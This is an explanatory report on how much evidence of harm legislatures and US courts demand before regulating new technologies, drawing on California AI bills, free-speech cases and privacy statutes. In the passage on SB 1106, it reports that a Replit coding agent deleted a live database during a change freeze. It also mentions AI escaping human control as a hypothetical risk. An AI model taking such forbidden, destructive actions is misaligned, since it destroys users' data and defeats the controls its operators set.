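# What evidence of harm legislatures demand before regulating emerging technologies

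## How lawmakers record evidence of harm

Before regulating a new technology such as drones, social media or artificial intelligence (AI), a legislature has to judge whether the technology does, or could do, enough harm to justify a law. Legislators often decide this before anyone has collected reliable statistics. Supporters of a law present the evidence they have, such as the case of an injured constituent, a news story from another state, a disputed study or a forecast, and opponents reply that it is not enough.

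Evidence of what lawmakers saw and how they responded survives mainly in the legislative record, the documents a legislature leaves about a bill. These include its findings, staff analyses, testimony, debates, votes and any veto message. Lawyers are the usual readers. Since 1872, a California statute has required judges to follow the legislature's intention where they can, and courts have increasingly relied on such records to find it, according to the California State Archives. The records can also help show how much evidence of harm lawmakers want before they act.

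### From introduction to signature or veto

Bills follow a similar route in Congress and in the American states. A member, called the author or sponsor, introduces a bill, and the chamber's leaders send it to a committee that specialises in the subject. The committee holds a hearing, may amend the bill, and votes. In many legislatures another committee then examines the cost. The whole chamber debates and votes, the other chamber repeats these steps, and the governor or president signs or vetoes the bill. Nearly every step produces a document, as the University of Oregon's *Finding and Using Legislative History* sets out. Some documents are older than the bill, because committees of Congress may commission studies or hear experts before anyone drafts it.

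Lawmakers can record evidence of harm in the bill itself, as legislative findings. These are statements of fact, usually placed at the start, that explain why the law is needed. They don't require anyone to do anything, but members vote on them with the rest of the bill, so they come closer than any other document to a collective statement of what the legislature believed. The author's statement, a short argument for the bill, gives only one member's view.

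The committee analysis is usually more informative than either. It is a staff report that tells committee members what a bill does, why its author proposed it and who opposes it. A typical one is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), on a California bill about "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. Staff recorded no opposition to the bill, which would have defined the term in law and required the state's emergency office to consider such systems in a risk analysis it already has to write. The bill's author cited no injury but argued that without clear distinctions the legislature might regulate some tools too heavily and others too lightly. Staff supplied the example of harm, quoting a press report about a coding agent made by the company Replit. The agent reportedly deleted a live database, with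 data on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes.

Testimony is often shorter than an outsider would expect. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript from a nonprofit news organisation that covers California politics, records a hearing on SB 53, a bill about the most capable AI models. The chair allowed two witnesses per side and gave each two minutes. The California Chamber of Commerce's witness referred members to a letter for the details. The committee's vice chair asked the bill's author to describe the worst scenario he had in mind. Such questions are worth looking for because they are among the few places where members reveal which evidence they themselves want.

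Floor debate adds speeches to the record, which members mostly make after deciding how to vote. A veto message differs because a single official, the governor or president, explains their own decision to reject a bill.

In parliamentary systems, the government drafts most of the bills that become law and publishes much of the evidence for them alongside the text. An explanatory memorandum (for bills in the United Kingdom, "explanatory notes") describes what each provision does and why the government wants it. An impact assessment defines the problem and estimates the costs and benefits of several responses, normally including doing nothing. The European Commission publishes both with its major proposals. These documents present the case for a law more systematically than most American records do, but they are written by the body proposing the law.

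### Four kinds of evidence about harm

Suppose that a state legislature is considering a bill on delivery robots, the knee-high machines that carry groceries along pavements.

A **local incident** is a documented harm to people in the territory the legislature governs, such as when a robot in the state capital knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a hip. If the same accident happens two states away, it is an **out-of-jurisdiction case**. The injury is just as serious, but an opponent of regulation can argue that the other state has narrower pavements or a worse operator.

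If a robot rolls off the kerb in front of a school bus, but the driver brakes in time and nobody is hurt, the event is a **near miss**. A near miss could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. Legislators hear about near misses only if somebody records them, and companies have little reason to do so unless the law requires it.

Finally, an engineer testifies that an intruder could take over a company's whole fleet and drive hundreds of robots onto a motorway at once. Nobody has recorded such an attack, so it is a **hypothetical risk**. If the engineer then takes control of one robot in an empty car park, the evidence is much better, but the risk remains hypothetical because the predicted harm has not occurred. Much of the evidence about advanced AI is of this sort.

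The labels describe what someone has documented, and where. They do not rank severity. The fleet attack, for example, would be far worse than the broken hip. The labels also depend on which state is applying them, since an incident that is local to one state is out-of-jurisdiction for every other. Researchers who catalogue AI incidents make part of the same distinction, though whether the victim lived in a particular district matters less to them than to legislators. The harm framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur.

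Legislative records do not always show whether a harm affected the state's own residents. For example, the passage on the deleted database in the SB 1106 analysis gives no location for the company or the executives, so a reader cannot tell whether any Californians were affected.

### Inferring a standard of proof from outcomes

Legislatures seldom state a standard of proof for harm. In court, a criminal jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, and a civil court usually decides what is more likely than not. Courts may later demand proof for certain laws, notably those that restrict speech, but no general rule sets how probable a harm must be before a legislator votes for a bill.

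What lawmakers require therefore has to be inferred from what they did. When a bill passes, the evidence was enough for that text, given its cost and the opposition to it, though a weaker case might also have been enough. Insufficient evidence may be the reason a bill fails. A bill that is narrowed before it passes can be more informative than either outcome, because members accepted some duties and refused others on roughly the same evidence. The successive texts on CalMatters' *SB 53* page show one such change. An earlier version would have required large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030, but the enacted law has no such duty.

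Even a change like that can wrongly suggest that lawmakers found a risk unproven. SB 833, another California bill, would have required human oversight of AI systems that state agencies use to run critical infrastructure. The bill's author removed a system for reporting incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833 (McNerney)* (2025) attributes the removal to concerns about the provision, including possible conflicts with related bills. Staff added that the removal appeared to have dealt with the industry's main objection.

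A larger difficulty is that legislators rarely reject bills publicly. CalMatters (2024) traced all 2,403 bills that failed in California's 2023–24 session, excluding budget placeholders.

| How the bill failed | Bills | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shelved by an appropriations committee ("suspense file") | 1,045 | 43% |
| Never given a hearing by a committee chair | 668 | 28% |
| Withdrawn by the author | 364 | 15% |
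| Heard at least once, then not taken up again | 274 | 11% |
| Too few members voted | 27 | 1% |
| A majority voted no | 25 | 1% |

The governor vetoed 189 bills, more than seven times as many as the legislature voted down. Vetoes are therefore by far the best-documented refusals, so a study that relies on them will reveal more about governors than legislators.

The suspense file accounts for the largest group. Bills above a cost threshold go there, and twice a year the appropriations committees rapidly announce which ones may proceed. In May 2026 the two committees stopped 259 of 969, about a quarter. The file was originally meant for weighing spending proposals against each other, but CalMatters (2026) reports that lawmakers decide the results in secret beforehand and also use it to get rid of controversial bills quietly. SB 1106 and SB 833 both stopped there after passing the Senate 39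 to 0 and 37 to 0. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists both as "Hold in committee" without giving a reason, which may have been money, overlap with other laws, a private objection or doubt about the danger.

Insiders confirm that the official reason for stopping a bill can be a cover. Lorena Gonzalez, a former California legislator quoted by LAist, recalled that policy committee chairs would bring her bills they felt they couldn't stop and suggest that she do it. Lobbying leaves even fewer traces. The California State Senate's *What did California lawmakers talk about this year?* summarises a CalMatters analysis which found that most California bills get hardly any public discussion, often because the bargaining with lobbyists has already taken place in private. When members do give reasons, they choose ones they can defend. A senator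 who opposes a bill because a large employer dislikes it can say that the evidence is thin, and the record won't show whether that doubt was sincere.

Even abundant evidence does not guarantee that lawmakers will record an answer. CBS News' *Using new AI, grieving moms discover California lawmakers killed popular fentanyl bill* describes a hearing at which more than 100 people testified, most of them in favour. The bill had 22 co-authors from both parties, but it failed because four senators on the committee did not vote. The four may have required a very high standard of proof, but it is at least as likely that they objected to the remedy and did not dispute the evidence of harm.

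Many states also keep few written records of legislative debate. Brown (2011), in *An Evaluation of State Legislative History Websites*, scored every state's online records and found that most states do not transcribe debates or hearings; only Pennsylvania, Connecticut, Maine and Illinois earned any points for online transcripts. That survey is old, and video has since become common, but records still vary widely between states. Missouri's legislature publishes no committee hearings or reports, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *State Legislative History*, so a researcher may only be able to compare successive versions of a bill. The Nebraska Legislature provides the introducer's statement of intent, hearing transcripts and verbatim floor debate. California does not transcribe its hearings, but CalMatters runs a searchable database of everything said in the state's public hearings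 and announced its extension to Hawaii in September 2025 (CalMatters, 2025). Records are even scarcer for older technologies. Nearly all states lack any record of floor debates from before about the 1960s, while Britain has the parliamentary reports known as Hansard (Legal History Blog, 2013).

Some legislative rules produce better records of bills that fail. Colorado's voters decided in 1988 that every bill must have a public hearing, so even a bill with no chance of passing gets a hearing on the record. The political scientist Peverill Squire told CalMatters that it was not clear the rule had made the process more transparent, because legislators have many other ways to avoid a thorough debate.

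### What a count of statutes can and cannot reveal

A researcher might try to avoid the problem of motive by counting what legislatures enact. For AI, the most useful attempt is *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, a two-part analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project. It covers 147 items that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. AGORA is an archive of AI laws and policies whose annotators tag each text by subject, the risks and harms it addresses, and the means it uses.

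The 147 items come from about two dozen statutes, most of them chiefly about something other than AI. The archive's staff divide long statutes into parts, so an item may be a single section. Of the 147, 111 come from the defence authorisation acts, which Congress passes once a year, and the other 36 come from 19 further laws.

In the part on risks and harms, Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam (2025) found that the items most often address harm to health or safety, violations of rights or liberties, and harm to infrastructure. About twice as many items deal with risks as with harms. In AGORA, a "risk" is a property of a system, such as insecurity or unreliability, and a "harm" is what may result from it. The most common instruments are mild: studies, evaluations, funding, meetings and further guidance. Few items impose performance requirements. This suggests that Congress has been willing to study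 AI without much proof of harm, but has seldom restricted it.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* defines "harms addressed" as potential consequences that a text is meant to prevent, so a local incident and a hypothetical risk receive the same tag. The tags are therefore not a list of injuries that moved Congress to act. One section of the 2021 defence act, tagged for violations of rights, orders a study of how outsiders exploit service members' personal information online. The order suggests that lawmakers were worried but thought they knew too little. The infrastructure tag covers assessments of the threat from drone swarms, which is a concern about enemies more than about products on sale.

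Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that annotators consider only operative text, the parts of a law with practical effect. The archive excludes documents that mention AI only in their "findings of Congress." This rule is sensible for a catalogue of rules, but it leaves out the passages where legislators give their reasons and describe the evidence. The annotators' tags also involve judgment. When separate pairs of annotators coded the same 21 documents, their agreement averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and fell to 0.43 for the most difficult tag.

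The count also omits every bill that failed, although AGORA itself collects proposed federal laws. A review by George Washington University (2023), seven months into the 2023–24 Congress, found that new bills were beginning to mention "existential" risks, such as an AI system escaping human control, alongside nearer ones such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A count of enacted laws cannot show how Congress weighed the evidence for bills it never passed. To learn that, a researcher has to compare bills that passed with similar bills that failed, and read whatever documents each left behind.

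## What courts require lawmakers to prove

In the United States, people and companies affected by a law can ask a court to strike it down as unconstitutional, and judges may then examine the evidence of harm behind it. How much evidence they require depends more on which right the law affects than on how dangerous the technology is. They require more for a rule about what people may read, watch or post, which restricts speech protected by the First Amendment, than for a rule about a delivery robot's brakes, which affects no right that courts closely protect.

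Judges apply three levels of scrutiny, which set how strong the government's justification for a law must be. Most economic and safety rules get rational-basis review, the most lenient. Content-neutral laws, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, burden speech for reasons unrelated to its message and get intermediate scrutiny. Content-based laws, which restrict speech because of its subject or message, normally get strict scrutiny, and few of them survive it.

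### Ordinary economic rules

The U.S. Supreme Court described the lowest level most plainly in *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993). A federal law required cable television systems to obtain local franchises but exempted some that served only buildings under common ownership. Companies that ran wires from one rooftop satellite dish to several separately owned buildings did not qualify for the exemption and argued that the distinction was irrational.

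In FCC v. Beach Communications (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that regulated satellite dish systems more strictly when they linked separately owned buildings than when the buildings shared an owner. The Court held that lawmakers may act on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", and that challengers must disprove every conceivable justification, including ones Congress never considered. The justices suggested two themselves. A common owner could bargain for all the tenants, who would then need less protection, and the first company to put a dish on a block of separately owned buildings might gain a monopoly there.

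A hypothetical risk is enough to justify many rules about new technology. A state does not have to wait for an injury before it requires drones to carry lights or AI companies to test their products. The Constitution does not require an injury first, so a legislator who insists on one is expressing a political preference.

### Predictions about cable television

Courts require stronger proof when a law burdens speech. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations because it predicted that the companies would otherwise drop many of them, and that the dropped stations would decline or close. About 40 per cent of American households had no cable and relied on broadcasts. Cable companies said the law interfered with their choice of programmes.

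In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that intermediate scrutiny applied. Justice Kennedy, writing for a plurality of four justices, said the government had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the challenged law would relieve them in a direct and material way. The record did not yet settle either question, so the Court sent the case back to the lower court.

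The parties spent another 18 months gathering tens of thousands of pages of evidence. When the case returned in 1997, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law five to four. It asked only whether Congress had drawn "reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence", a less demanding test than the one judges apply to government agencies. Congress had held three years of hearings. It knew that cable reached at least 60 per cent of households, that nearly every cable company had a local monopoly, and that the ten largest had increased their share of subscribers from about 42 to 54 per cent in four years. Many also owned channels that competed with local stations. Broadcasters, who stood to gain from the law, had supplied some of this evidence. The majority accepted it because legislatures normally hear from the people a bill affects most, and because the cable companies had testified too.

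Judge Williams, dissenting in the lower court, pointed out that the number of broadcasters and their advertising revenues had grown during the years without such a rule. His colleagues answered that cable companies had refrained from dropping stations while Congress was investigating and the lawsuit was pending. Companies in any technology industry could likewise behave well while lawmakers are watching, leaving few harms to find. The argument is hard to refute, because its supporters can treat an absence of harm as a sign of danger. It was credible in *Turner* because there was other evidence that cable companies had already dropped stations and had a financial reason to drop more.

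A harm could therefore be "real", in Kennedy's phrase, before it was complete. Congress could act on a forecast if it could show what the forecast was based on.

### Borrowing another city's evidence

Judges developed the rules on where lawmakers may get their evidence mainly in cases about sex shops and adult cinemas. A city can restrict these businesses to reduce what courts call secondary effects, such as nearby crime or falling property values, but not merely because residents dislike the films. It needs some evidence that those effects exist.

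Renton, a city of about 32,000 people just south of Seattle, had no adult cinemas when its mayor suggested regulating them in 1980. The next year its council banned them within 1,000 feet of homes, churches and parks, and within a mile of schools. The council had no local incidents to cite, only cases from elsewhere, chiefly Seattle. A company that had bought two cinemas in the city sued, and an appeals court ruled against Renton because the council had no studies of the city's own problems.

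The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Renton v. Playtime Theatres, Inc.* (1986). It held that a city need not carry out new studies if it uses evidence from elsewhere that it "reasonably believed to be relevant". Seattle had studied its adult cinemas, and Washington's highest court had summarised the findings in an opinion. According to the majority, Renton's council had that opinion before it. It did not matter that Seattle had chosen a different remedy.

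Justice Brennan's dissent described a much weaker record. The council had never read the other cities' studies. Nobody had kept a record of the testimony at its hearings, and a city official could not recall any that explained how a cinema would affect a school or church. The council had added its findings only after the company sued. Brennan warned that a city could always find another city's ordinance to rely on. If twenty councils copy one law, they may all be relying on a single study, and any error in that study will affect all of their laws.

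In *Los Angeles v. Alameda Books*, the city relied on its own 1977 study, which found that robberies had increased three times faster, and prostitution 15 times faster, in Hollywood, where adult businesses were concentrated, than in the city as a whole. Los Angeles first required such businesses to keep apart. In 1983 it also banned two of them, such as a bookshop and a video arcade, from sharing a building, although the study had not examined the effect of shared buildings.

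The U.S. Supreme Court (2002) allowed the city to defend the ban. Four justices held that Los Angeles did not have to rule out every other explanation for the crime figures. They added that a city trying something new can't have data on whether it works. But they would not accept "shoddy data or reasoning", and they set out how a dispute should proceed:

1. The city offers evidence that fairly supports its reason for the law.
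2. The challengers try to cast doubt on it, by showing that the evidence does not support that reason or by producing contrary evidence.
3. If they succeed, the city has to add evidence that renews the support.

Justice Kennedy cast the deciding vote at the U.S. Supreme Court. He wrote that "very little evidence is required" at the outset, but he first asked what the evidence had to prove. A city had to argue that its law would reduce crime while leaving nearly as much speech as before. He imagined two neighbouring shops that together draw 100 customers a day and a crowd of thieves. If the shops were separated, each might draw 49 customers and no thieves. A city could not defend a law by arguing that closing a shop would remove its customers and therefore the crime around them, because that argument would justify closing every bookshop.

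Later cases show when evidence borrowed from other cities is not enough. Indianapolis made adult bookshops close overnight and on Sundays, and in 2003 it widened the definition to cover any shop with a quarter of its stock or sales in adult goods. In *Annex Books Inc v. City of Indianapolis* (2009), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit agreed that the evidence could come from Milwaukee or Memphis, if researchers had made a suitable effort to control for other variables. But the city's studies concerned rules that kept businesses apart, and none had tested the effect of closing hours. They also covered businesses with live shows or private booths, which three of the four shops in the lawsuit did not have. Most of the studies compared neighbourhoods at a single time, so they could not show whether the shops had attracted crime or their owners had simply chosen districts with low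 rents.

Indianapolis had one local figure, 41 indecency arrests in a year at the only shop with booths. The judges did not know whether the arrests had happened at night or on Sundays, or how they compared with arrests at bars. The city later offered a single study, which had found that dispersing shops reduced crime in a different city, but the court found that inadequate too, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Annex Books, Inc. v. City of Indianapolis, Ind* (2010).

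After a trial, Indianapolis's only remaining argument for making bookshops close at set hours was that it reduced armed robberies. In *Annex Books, Inc. v. City of Indianapolis* (2014), the Seventh Circuit found the change small and not statistically significant. Nobody had controlled for late-night taverns nearby or shown that the bookshops suffered more robberies than pharmacies or liquor stores, which could stay open. The court ordered the city to stop enforcing the closing hours, more than ten years after the lawsuit began. The same court also ruled against the Illinois village of Dix, which had offered no evidence, according to Iowa State University Extension's *Illinois village must produce some evidence of negative secondary effects*.

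Evidence taken from elsewhere therefore has to match both the product being regulated and the restriction being imposed. A study of one video app's night-time notifications might help another state justify restricting those notifications, but it would be poor support for banning teenagers from AI tutors.

### Violent video games

In 2005, California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. Legislators believed the games made children more aggressive, and they had studies by research psychologists to support that belief. Because the law restricted speech based on its content, the U.S. Supreme Court in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) required the state to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it.

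California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent video games and harm to minors. It argued that legislators could instead predict harm from competing studies, as in *Turner*. Justice Scalia's majority opinion rejected this argument because *Turner* concerned a content-neutral law. California's law restricted speech based on its content, so the state bore the risk of uncertainty and could not rely on "ambiguous proof".

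Most of the studies California cited showed only correlation, and the effects were slight. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state's main expert, Craig Anderson, had conceded in a similar case that the effects were about as large as those of violence on television, and that researchers had found the same effects in children who watched Bugs Bunny cartoons, which California had not restricted. The state also let children have the games if a parent, aunt or uncle approved, and the majority thought this was the wrong way to address a serious danger.

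Better studies might not have saved the law in *Brown*, because the majority said its failure to cover similar media was enough by itself to defeat it. Seven justices voted against the law, but two of them, Justice Alito and Chief Justice Roberts, did so only because its wording was imprecise. Alito thought judges should be slower to dismiss what legislators conclude about a new technology. Justice Breyer, who would have upheld the law, compiled long lists of studies on both sides and admitted he could not say which were right. That much uncertainty meant that the state lost in *Brown*, though under *Turner* it might have led the Court to defer to the legislature.

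In one of the earlier scares Scalia describes, the constitutional standard stopped a bill before it reached a court. In the early 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham campaigned against crime comics and convinced New York's legislature to pass a bill banning the sale of some of them to minors. Governor Thomas Dewey vetoed it as unconstitutional.

### TikTok and a threat that was still a prediction

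In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would bar American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok, the short-video app, unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of it in the United States. The government feared that China could use the app to collect data on its roughly 170 million American users and secretly influence what they watched.

Congress had a substantial record on China's ability and motive to use TikTok to collect Americans' data and manipulate what they saw. Members had held hearings and received classified briefings. They knew that the app collected a great deal of personal data, that Chinese law could require companies to help the intelligence services, and that China had spent years gathering data on Americans by other means. The executive branch had also negotiated with ByteDance over safeguards and judged its proposals inadequate. The evidence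 that China had already used TikTok for either purpose was much thinner. The government told the appeals court that it had no specific intelligence that China had forced TikTok to alter what Americans saw.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law as it applied to TikTok. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny because the concern about data was unrelated to the content of the videos. Even supposing that China had not yet obtained users' data through ByteDance, the justices followed *Turner* and asked whether Congress had reasonably inferred that it might. They gave extra weight to the government's judgment on national security. They relied on the public record and did not consider the classified evidence.

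The Court also did not decide whether fear of manipulation could have justified the sale. That question is harder because a law aimed at manipulation would look much more like a content-based one. The Court found that Congress would have passed the law because of its concerns about data alone. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but thought it would survive a stricter test.

The ruling is the best precedent for legislators who want to act before a threat materialises, but it is narrow. Lawmakers feared a foreign government that had collected such data before. Someone who predicts that an AI system will escape its developer's control cannot point to a comparable history, and judges may be less willing to defer to lawmakers outside national security.

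### Age checks and social media

Texas passed a law in 2023 requiring websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the state could keep this material from children and that the age check burdened adults only incidentally. Justice Kagan argued in dissent for strict scrutiny, though she thought the law might pass it.

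In *Paxton*, the U.S. Supreme Court majority did not make Texas prove that pornography injures children. The Court had settled that point in 1968, in *Ginsberg v. New York*. As the Court explained in *Brown*, material that is obscene for children has no First Amendment protection when sold to them, so a legislature's belief that it harms them only has to be "not irrational". *Paxton* is therefore of limited help to a state that wants to restrict lawful material.

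Most social media laws restrict access to lawful material, and NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, has challenged many of them. Its best-known case, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), concerned Florida and Texas laws on how platforms moderate posts, and the decision did not depend on proof of harm. The Supreme Court recognised that selecting posts for a feed can be protected expression, but returned both cases to the lower courts because those courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

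Lower courts have disagreed about how much states must prove:

- **Utah.** In 2024 a federal district judge blocked a law that required age checks and limited some features of minors' accounts. He applied strict scrutiny and found that the state had not shown a clear causal relationship between social media use and poor mental health.
- **California.** In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let most of a law on "addictive" feeds stand for the time being. NetChoice had not shown that every feed was expressive, so the judges did not require proof that feeds cause harm. They did block a rule on hiding "like" counts from minors, which they considered content-based.
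- **Florida.** In November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit let the state enforce limits on young teenagers' accounts while an appeal continued. It thought the law would probably survive intermediate scrutiny.

In August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-check law for the time being, without giving reasons. Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional, but that NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favoured blocking it immediately. His statement shows why such orders should not be treated as rulings on the evidence.

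### One thin record and three bills

Suppose a state legislature is worried about companion chatbots, AI programs that people talk to as friends. Its evidence is two news reports of teenagers in other states who hurt themselves after long chatbot conversations, a survey in which heavy users were lonelier than others, and a psychologist's prediction of worse harm to come.

The first bill would require companies to tell the state health department about any serious injury they learn of that involved their chatbot. It would probably survive a court challenge, because a duty to report facts to a regulator does not restrict anyone's conversations, and the two news reports are more evidence than rational-basis review requires.

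The second bill would bar anyone under 16 from having an account. It would probably fail under strict scrutiny, because the survey cannot show whether chatbots make teenagers lonely or lonely teenagers seek out chatbots. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would have a chance. It could start with the borrowed reports, but if the companies produced a good study that found no effect, the state would have to answer with stronger evidence, such as research that followed the same teenagers over time.

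The third bill would forbid chatbots from discussing suicide with anyone. This ban is content-based, and on this record it would almost certainly fail. Even strong evidence might not help, since the ban would block advice to people in a crisis but would not cover novels and films. But the companies would first have to establish that a chatbot's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies. If other courts agree, the third bill could need little more evidence than the first.

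A legislature in this position has a reason to begin with the reporting duty, which may produce the evidence that the other bills lack.

### Disclosure duties for AI developers

Reporting duties raise a constitutional problem because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. A state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. This test requires far less proof than strict scrutiny.

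Disputes arise when a law requires companies to disclose more than facts. The Texas law in *Paxton* originally also required websites to display warnings about pornography's effects on health. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, blocked that requirement in 2024 because the claims were too contentious. The same year, the Ninth Circuit stopped California from making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their online products might expose children to harmful content, reasoning that they would have to give opinions on a disputed subject and then censor content for the state based on those opinions.

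AI developers could use these rulings against some safety laws. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their own safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. The incident reports look easiest to defend, because they describe past events and resemble the reports that drug companies and airlines already make. A duty to publish an estimate of how likely a model is to cause mass casualties would be harder to defend, because a developer could argue that any such estimate is a controversial opinion.

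The state could reasonably answer that the Ninth Circuit cases concerned companies' judgments about other people's speech, whereas a safety report describes a company's own product in words the developer can choose. Judges might still see a forecast of catastrophe as different from a list of ingredients. Legislators can reduce that risk by asking developers which tests they ran, what the results were and what they did about them. A court could treat those answers as facts even if experts disagree about how dangerous the model is.

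## Local incidents and privacy laws

Campaigners for regulation often assume that one vivid local case will persuade a legislature to act. Privacy law is a good test of this because several American privacy statutes were each prompted by a single event. Congress passed two of the five laws below, and state legislatures passed the other three. For Congress, any harm in the United States counts as a local incident.

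| Law | Incident | People affected | Incident to enactment | Other evidence lawmakers had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Privacy Protection Act (Congress, 1988) | A newspaper described a judge's video rentals | One family | 13 months | Requests for other customers' records, which shops had refused |
| Driver's Privacy Protection Act (Congress, 1994) | A stalker used motor vehicle records to find and kill an actress | One person killed | 5 years 2 months | Anecdotes about other stalkers and robbers |
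| Breach-notification law, SB 1386 (California, 2002) | An intruder broke into the state's payroll data | About 265,000 exposed, no known misuse | Under 6 months | Rising police figures for identity theft |
| Biometric Information Privacy Act (Illinois, 2008) | A company that held shoppers' fingerprints went bankrupt | Thousands worried, no known misuse | About 10 months | Predictions about stolen fingerprints |
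| Ban on employers demanding passwords (Maryland, 2012) | A state agency asked a prison officer for his Facebook password | One officer named | About 17 months | Similar reports from other states |

### One disclosure and 100 million rentals

In September 1987 the Senate Judiciary Committee held hearings on Robert Bork, President Reagan's nominee to the Supreme Court. Many senators objected to Bork's limited view of the constitutional right to privacy. During the hearings, *City Paper*, a Washington weekly, published a profile of him based on the titles of 146 films his family had rented. Senators on both sides of the nomination denounced the article, and a congressman introduced a bill the next month.

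The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (1988), calls the profile the impetus for the law. It says that similar incidents had occurred but describes only one, in which a lawyer asked for a husband's rental records, hoping to show that he was an unfit father. The shop seems to have refused the request. A video industry witness described what sounds like the same case at a joint hearing in August 1988, published as the House and Senate Judiciary Committees' *Video and Library Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (1989).

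The witness was Vans Stevenson of Erol's, a chain with 165 shops, who also spoke for the video dealers' trade association. He supported the bill but told members that he knew of only three requests for a customer's records at Erol's in seven years and 100 million rentals. The requests came from a Secret Service agent, a housing department investigator and a divorce lawyer, and Erol's refused them all. He listed several more attempts at other shops, said they had also failed, and saw "no pattern of abuse" in video retailing.

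Some members noticed that the evidence was thin. Carlos Moorhead, a California Republican, warned against legislating where there were no problems. Companies that sold videos by mail and rented out their customer lists said nobody had ever shown that they exposed anyone. Janlori Goldman of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) conceded that this might be true, but asked why they would then oppose a law that matched what they already did.

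Goldman's reply would justify almost any rule that costs little to follow. The marketers answered that this rule would cost them a good deal, because the draft would stop them from renting out lists of people who had bought, for example, golf videos. They won a concession in the final law, which lets a company reveal the subject matter of a customer's videos for marketing if the customer has had a chance to opt out.

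Librarians had more incidents to report than video shops. Judith Krug of the American Library Association told the hearing that a sheriff's office in Louisiana had demanded the names of everyone who had borrowed books on the occult. In Albany, New York, a student found an abandoned baby and took it to the authorities. Police then asked her college library for her borrowing record to see whether she had been reading about infant care.

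The bill originally covered libraries as well as video shops. The Senate Judiciary Committee dropped libraries because it could not settle how the rule would apply to law enforcement. Thirty-eight states already protected library records, which may have made the library provisions easier to drop. Those provisions had more incidents to support them, yet the video provisions, supported by one famous incident, passed the Senate without objection and the House by voice vote.

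Bork was famous, and members could easily imagine themselves in his place, which helped the bill. Senator Patrick Leahy, its sponsor, said it was nobody's business what "Oliver North or Robert Bork or Griffin Bell or Pat Leahy" watched at home. The bill also had few opponents. Video dealers wanted it, partly because it would clarify how to respond to subpoenas, and the sponsors had rewritten the police provisions to satisfy the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). It is hard to tell how much the incident would have helped a bill that the industry opposed.

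### Five years after a murder

On 18 July 1989 Robert Bardo, an obsessed fan, shot the television actress Rebecca Schaeffer at her home in Los Angeles. He had hired a private detective, who got her address from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. At the time anyone could buy a driver's record for a few dollars, and the department handled nearly 16 million requests a year (Kim, 1999, *The Driver's Privacy Protection Act*).

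Congress acted more slowly on this case than on Bork's even though the harm was more severe, which suggests that severity does not decide how fast legislatures move. California responded with a measure allowing drivers to list a business address or post office box. Senator Barbara Boxer of California did not introduce the federal bill until October 1993.

*License Revoked* (Callahan, 1995) describes how Boxer worked on the bill for six months before announcing it. By then ten other senators and 21 organisations had signed on, including groups representing doctors, police, crime victims and supporters of abortion rights. She told conservatives about stalkers, and told liberals that anti-abortion activists could use the records to find doctors and patients. The Senate passed the bill three weeks after she introduced it, without a hearing, after a late-night discussion among six senators. The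 murder had happened four years earlier, but the coalition behind the bill was new.

Callahan was unsympathetic to the law and wrote for a journalism magazine whose readers were about to lose access to the records. Still, the criticism of its evidence is specific: supporters told a handful of anecdotes and offered no statistics to show that open records were a grave danger. EPIC's *The Drivers Privacy Protection Act (DPPA)*, a page from a privacy advocacy group, gives other anecdotes, including one about home robbers in Iowa. According to Kim, a victims' organisation brought figures to a House hearing in 1994, in testimony on the privacy of domestic abuse victims. The evidence lacked a figure for the share of those 16 million annual requests that came from people who meant harm.

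Boxer answered the demand for more cases by asking, "Can we afford to wait until every state has their own tragedy?" Motor vehicle records were open in 34 states, and a stalker could use them the same way in any of those states. The murder was therefore relevant outside the state where it happened, though a state legislator in Ohio could have dismissed it as out of jurisdiction. One incident can be good evidence that a method works, even if it is weak evidence of how many people use it.

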